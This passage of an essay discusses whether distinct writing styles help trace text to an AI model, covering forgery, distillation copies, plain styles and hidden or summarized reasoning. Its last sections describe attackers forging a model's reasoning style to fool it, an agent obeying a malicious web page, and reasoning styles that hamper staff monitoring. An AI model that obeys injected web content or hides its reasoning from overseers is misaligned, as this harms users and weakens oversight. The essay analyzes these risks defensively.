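| 50% | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

A distinct style would be very useful for proving origin where nobody has a reason to forge it. It would hardly help, and could even do slight harm, if half of the texts the model didn't write were forgeries. It would therefore be least useful in the most important disputes, where someone is likely to have a motive to forge.

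Classifiers already do very well at identifying which model wrote an unaltered chat answer when the list of candidates is short, which leaves less room for more distinct styles to improve the results. More distinct styles would help with new versions and new kinds of writing only if a model's habits stayed the same across them, and so far these habits have changed quickly.

A distinct style helps a company trace copies of its model by giving it a reason to look more closely at a rival's. But a student model does not reproduce its teacher's style exactly, so a company that looked only for an exact match could miss a copy. Modarres and colleagues compared three smaller models with the larger ones they had learned from, and a classifier could tell student from teacher 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time.

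### The case for a plain style

A plainer style removes distractions that few users want, such as stray mentions of goblins. It also removes false confidence that style can identify which model wrote a text. If everyone knew that style is weak evidence of a text's source, nobody could damage a company by copying its model's mannerisms, and people who needed proof would turn to records, watermarks or signatures. Someone who happens to write like a famous chatbot would be less likely to be accused of using one.

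However, training a model to write more plainly would remove only the habits that people can notice. The rest of the fingerprint, much of it in vocabulary, would remain. Ordinary readers could be left with no clues, while people with a trained classifier could still identify the model and a well-equipped forger could still copy its style.

This may already be happening. In Qiu and colleagues' study, people's ratings of how similar two answers were in style depended mostly on lists, headings, length and paragraphs. From 2024 to 2026, differences in how models used lists shrank by about 40%, while differences in vocabulary and closings, which had little effect on the ratings, grew.

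A plain style doesn't protect the provider's customers from a substituted model, but it doesn't expose them to one either, because customers who can question the service can still run Bruckner's one-word test, which leaves almost no room for style.

The case for training a model to write more plainly is stronger when readers have other evidence of where its text came from. If the provider offers a watermark detector and keeps good records, readers lose little when the model's obvious habits disappear. Without these, a plainer style mainly makes the text harder to trace.

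### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can decide how to present a model's reasoning independently of the style of its answers. Users have to see the answers, but the provider can show the reasoning in full, summarize it or hide it. Anthropic, for example, shows Claude's users only a summary, so they get no direct samples of Claude's reasoning style.

If attackers have fewer samples of a model's reasoning, their forgeries should be less convincing to it. Judging by Illendula and colleagues' attacks with typed labels, an attacker who had to borrow another model's reasoning might succeed about a third as often. The benefit could be smaller, because the texts in those attacks differed in more than style, and because many model families reason so similarly that samples from an open model might work instead.

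Hidden reasoning may not stay hidden either, since people try to recover it for distillation. Developers of open models can't hide it at all, since anyone can run the model and read everything it writes.

A provider could go further and train a model to reason in an unusual style that outsiders never see. The style would work a little like a password. But a provider can replace a leaked password or watermark key at once, whereas changing a leaked style means retraining the model. An unusual style could also make the reasoning harder for the provider's staff to read when they check what the model is about to do.

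Summaries already put outsiders at a similar disadvantage. If a user's agent has obeyed a malicious web page, a short summary of its reasoning may not show this, even if the full reasoning quotes the page. The provider can keep the full text and search it for signs of an attack, but customers and independent researchers have to rely on the provider to look and to tell them what it finds.
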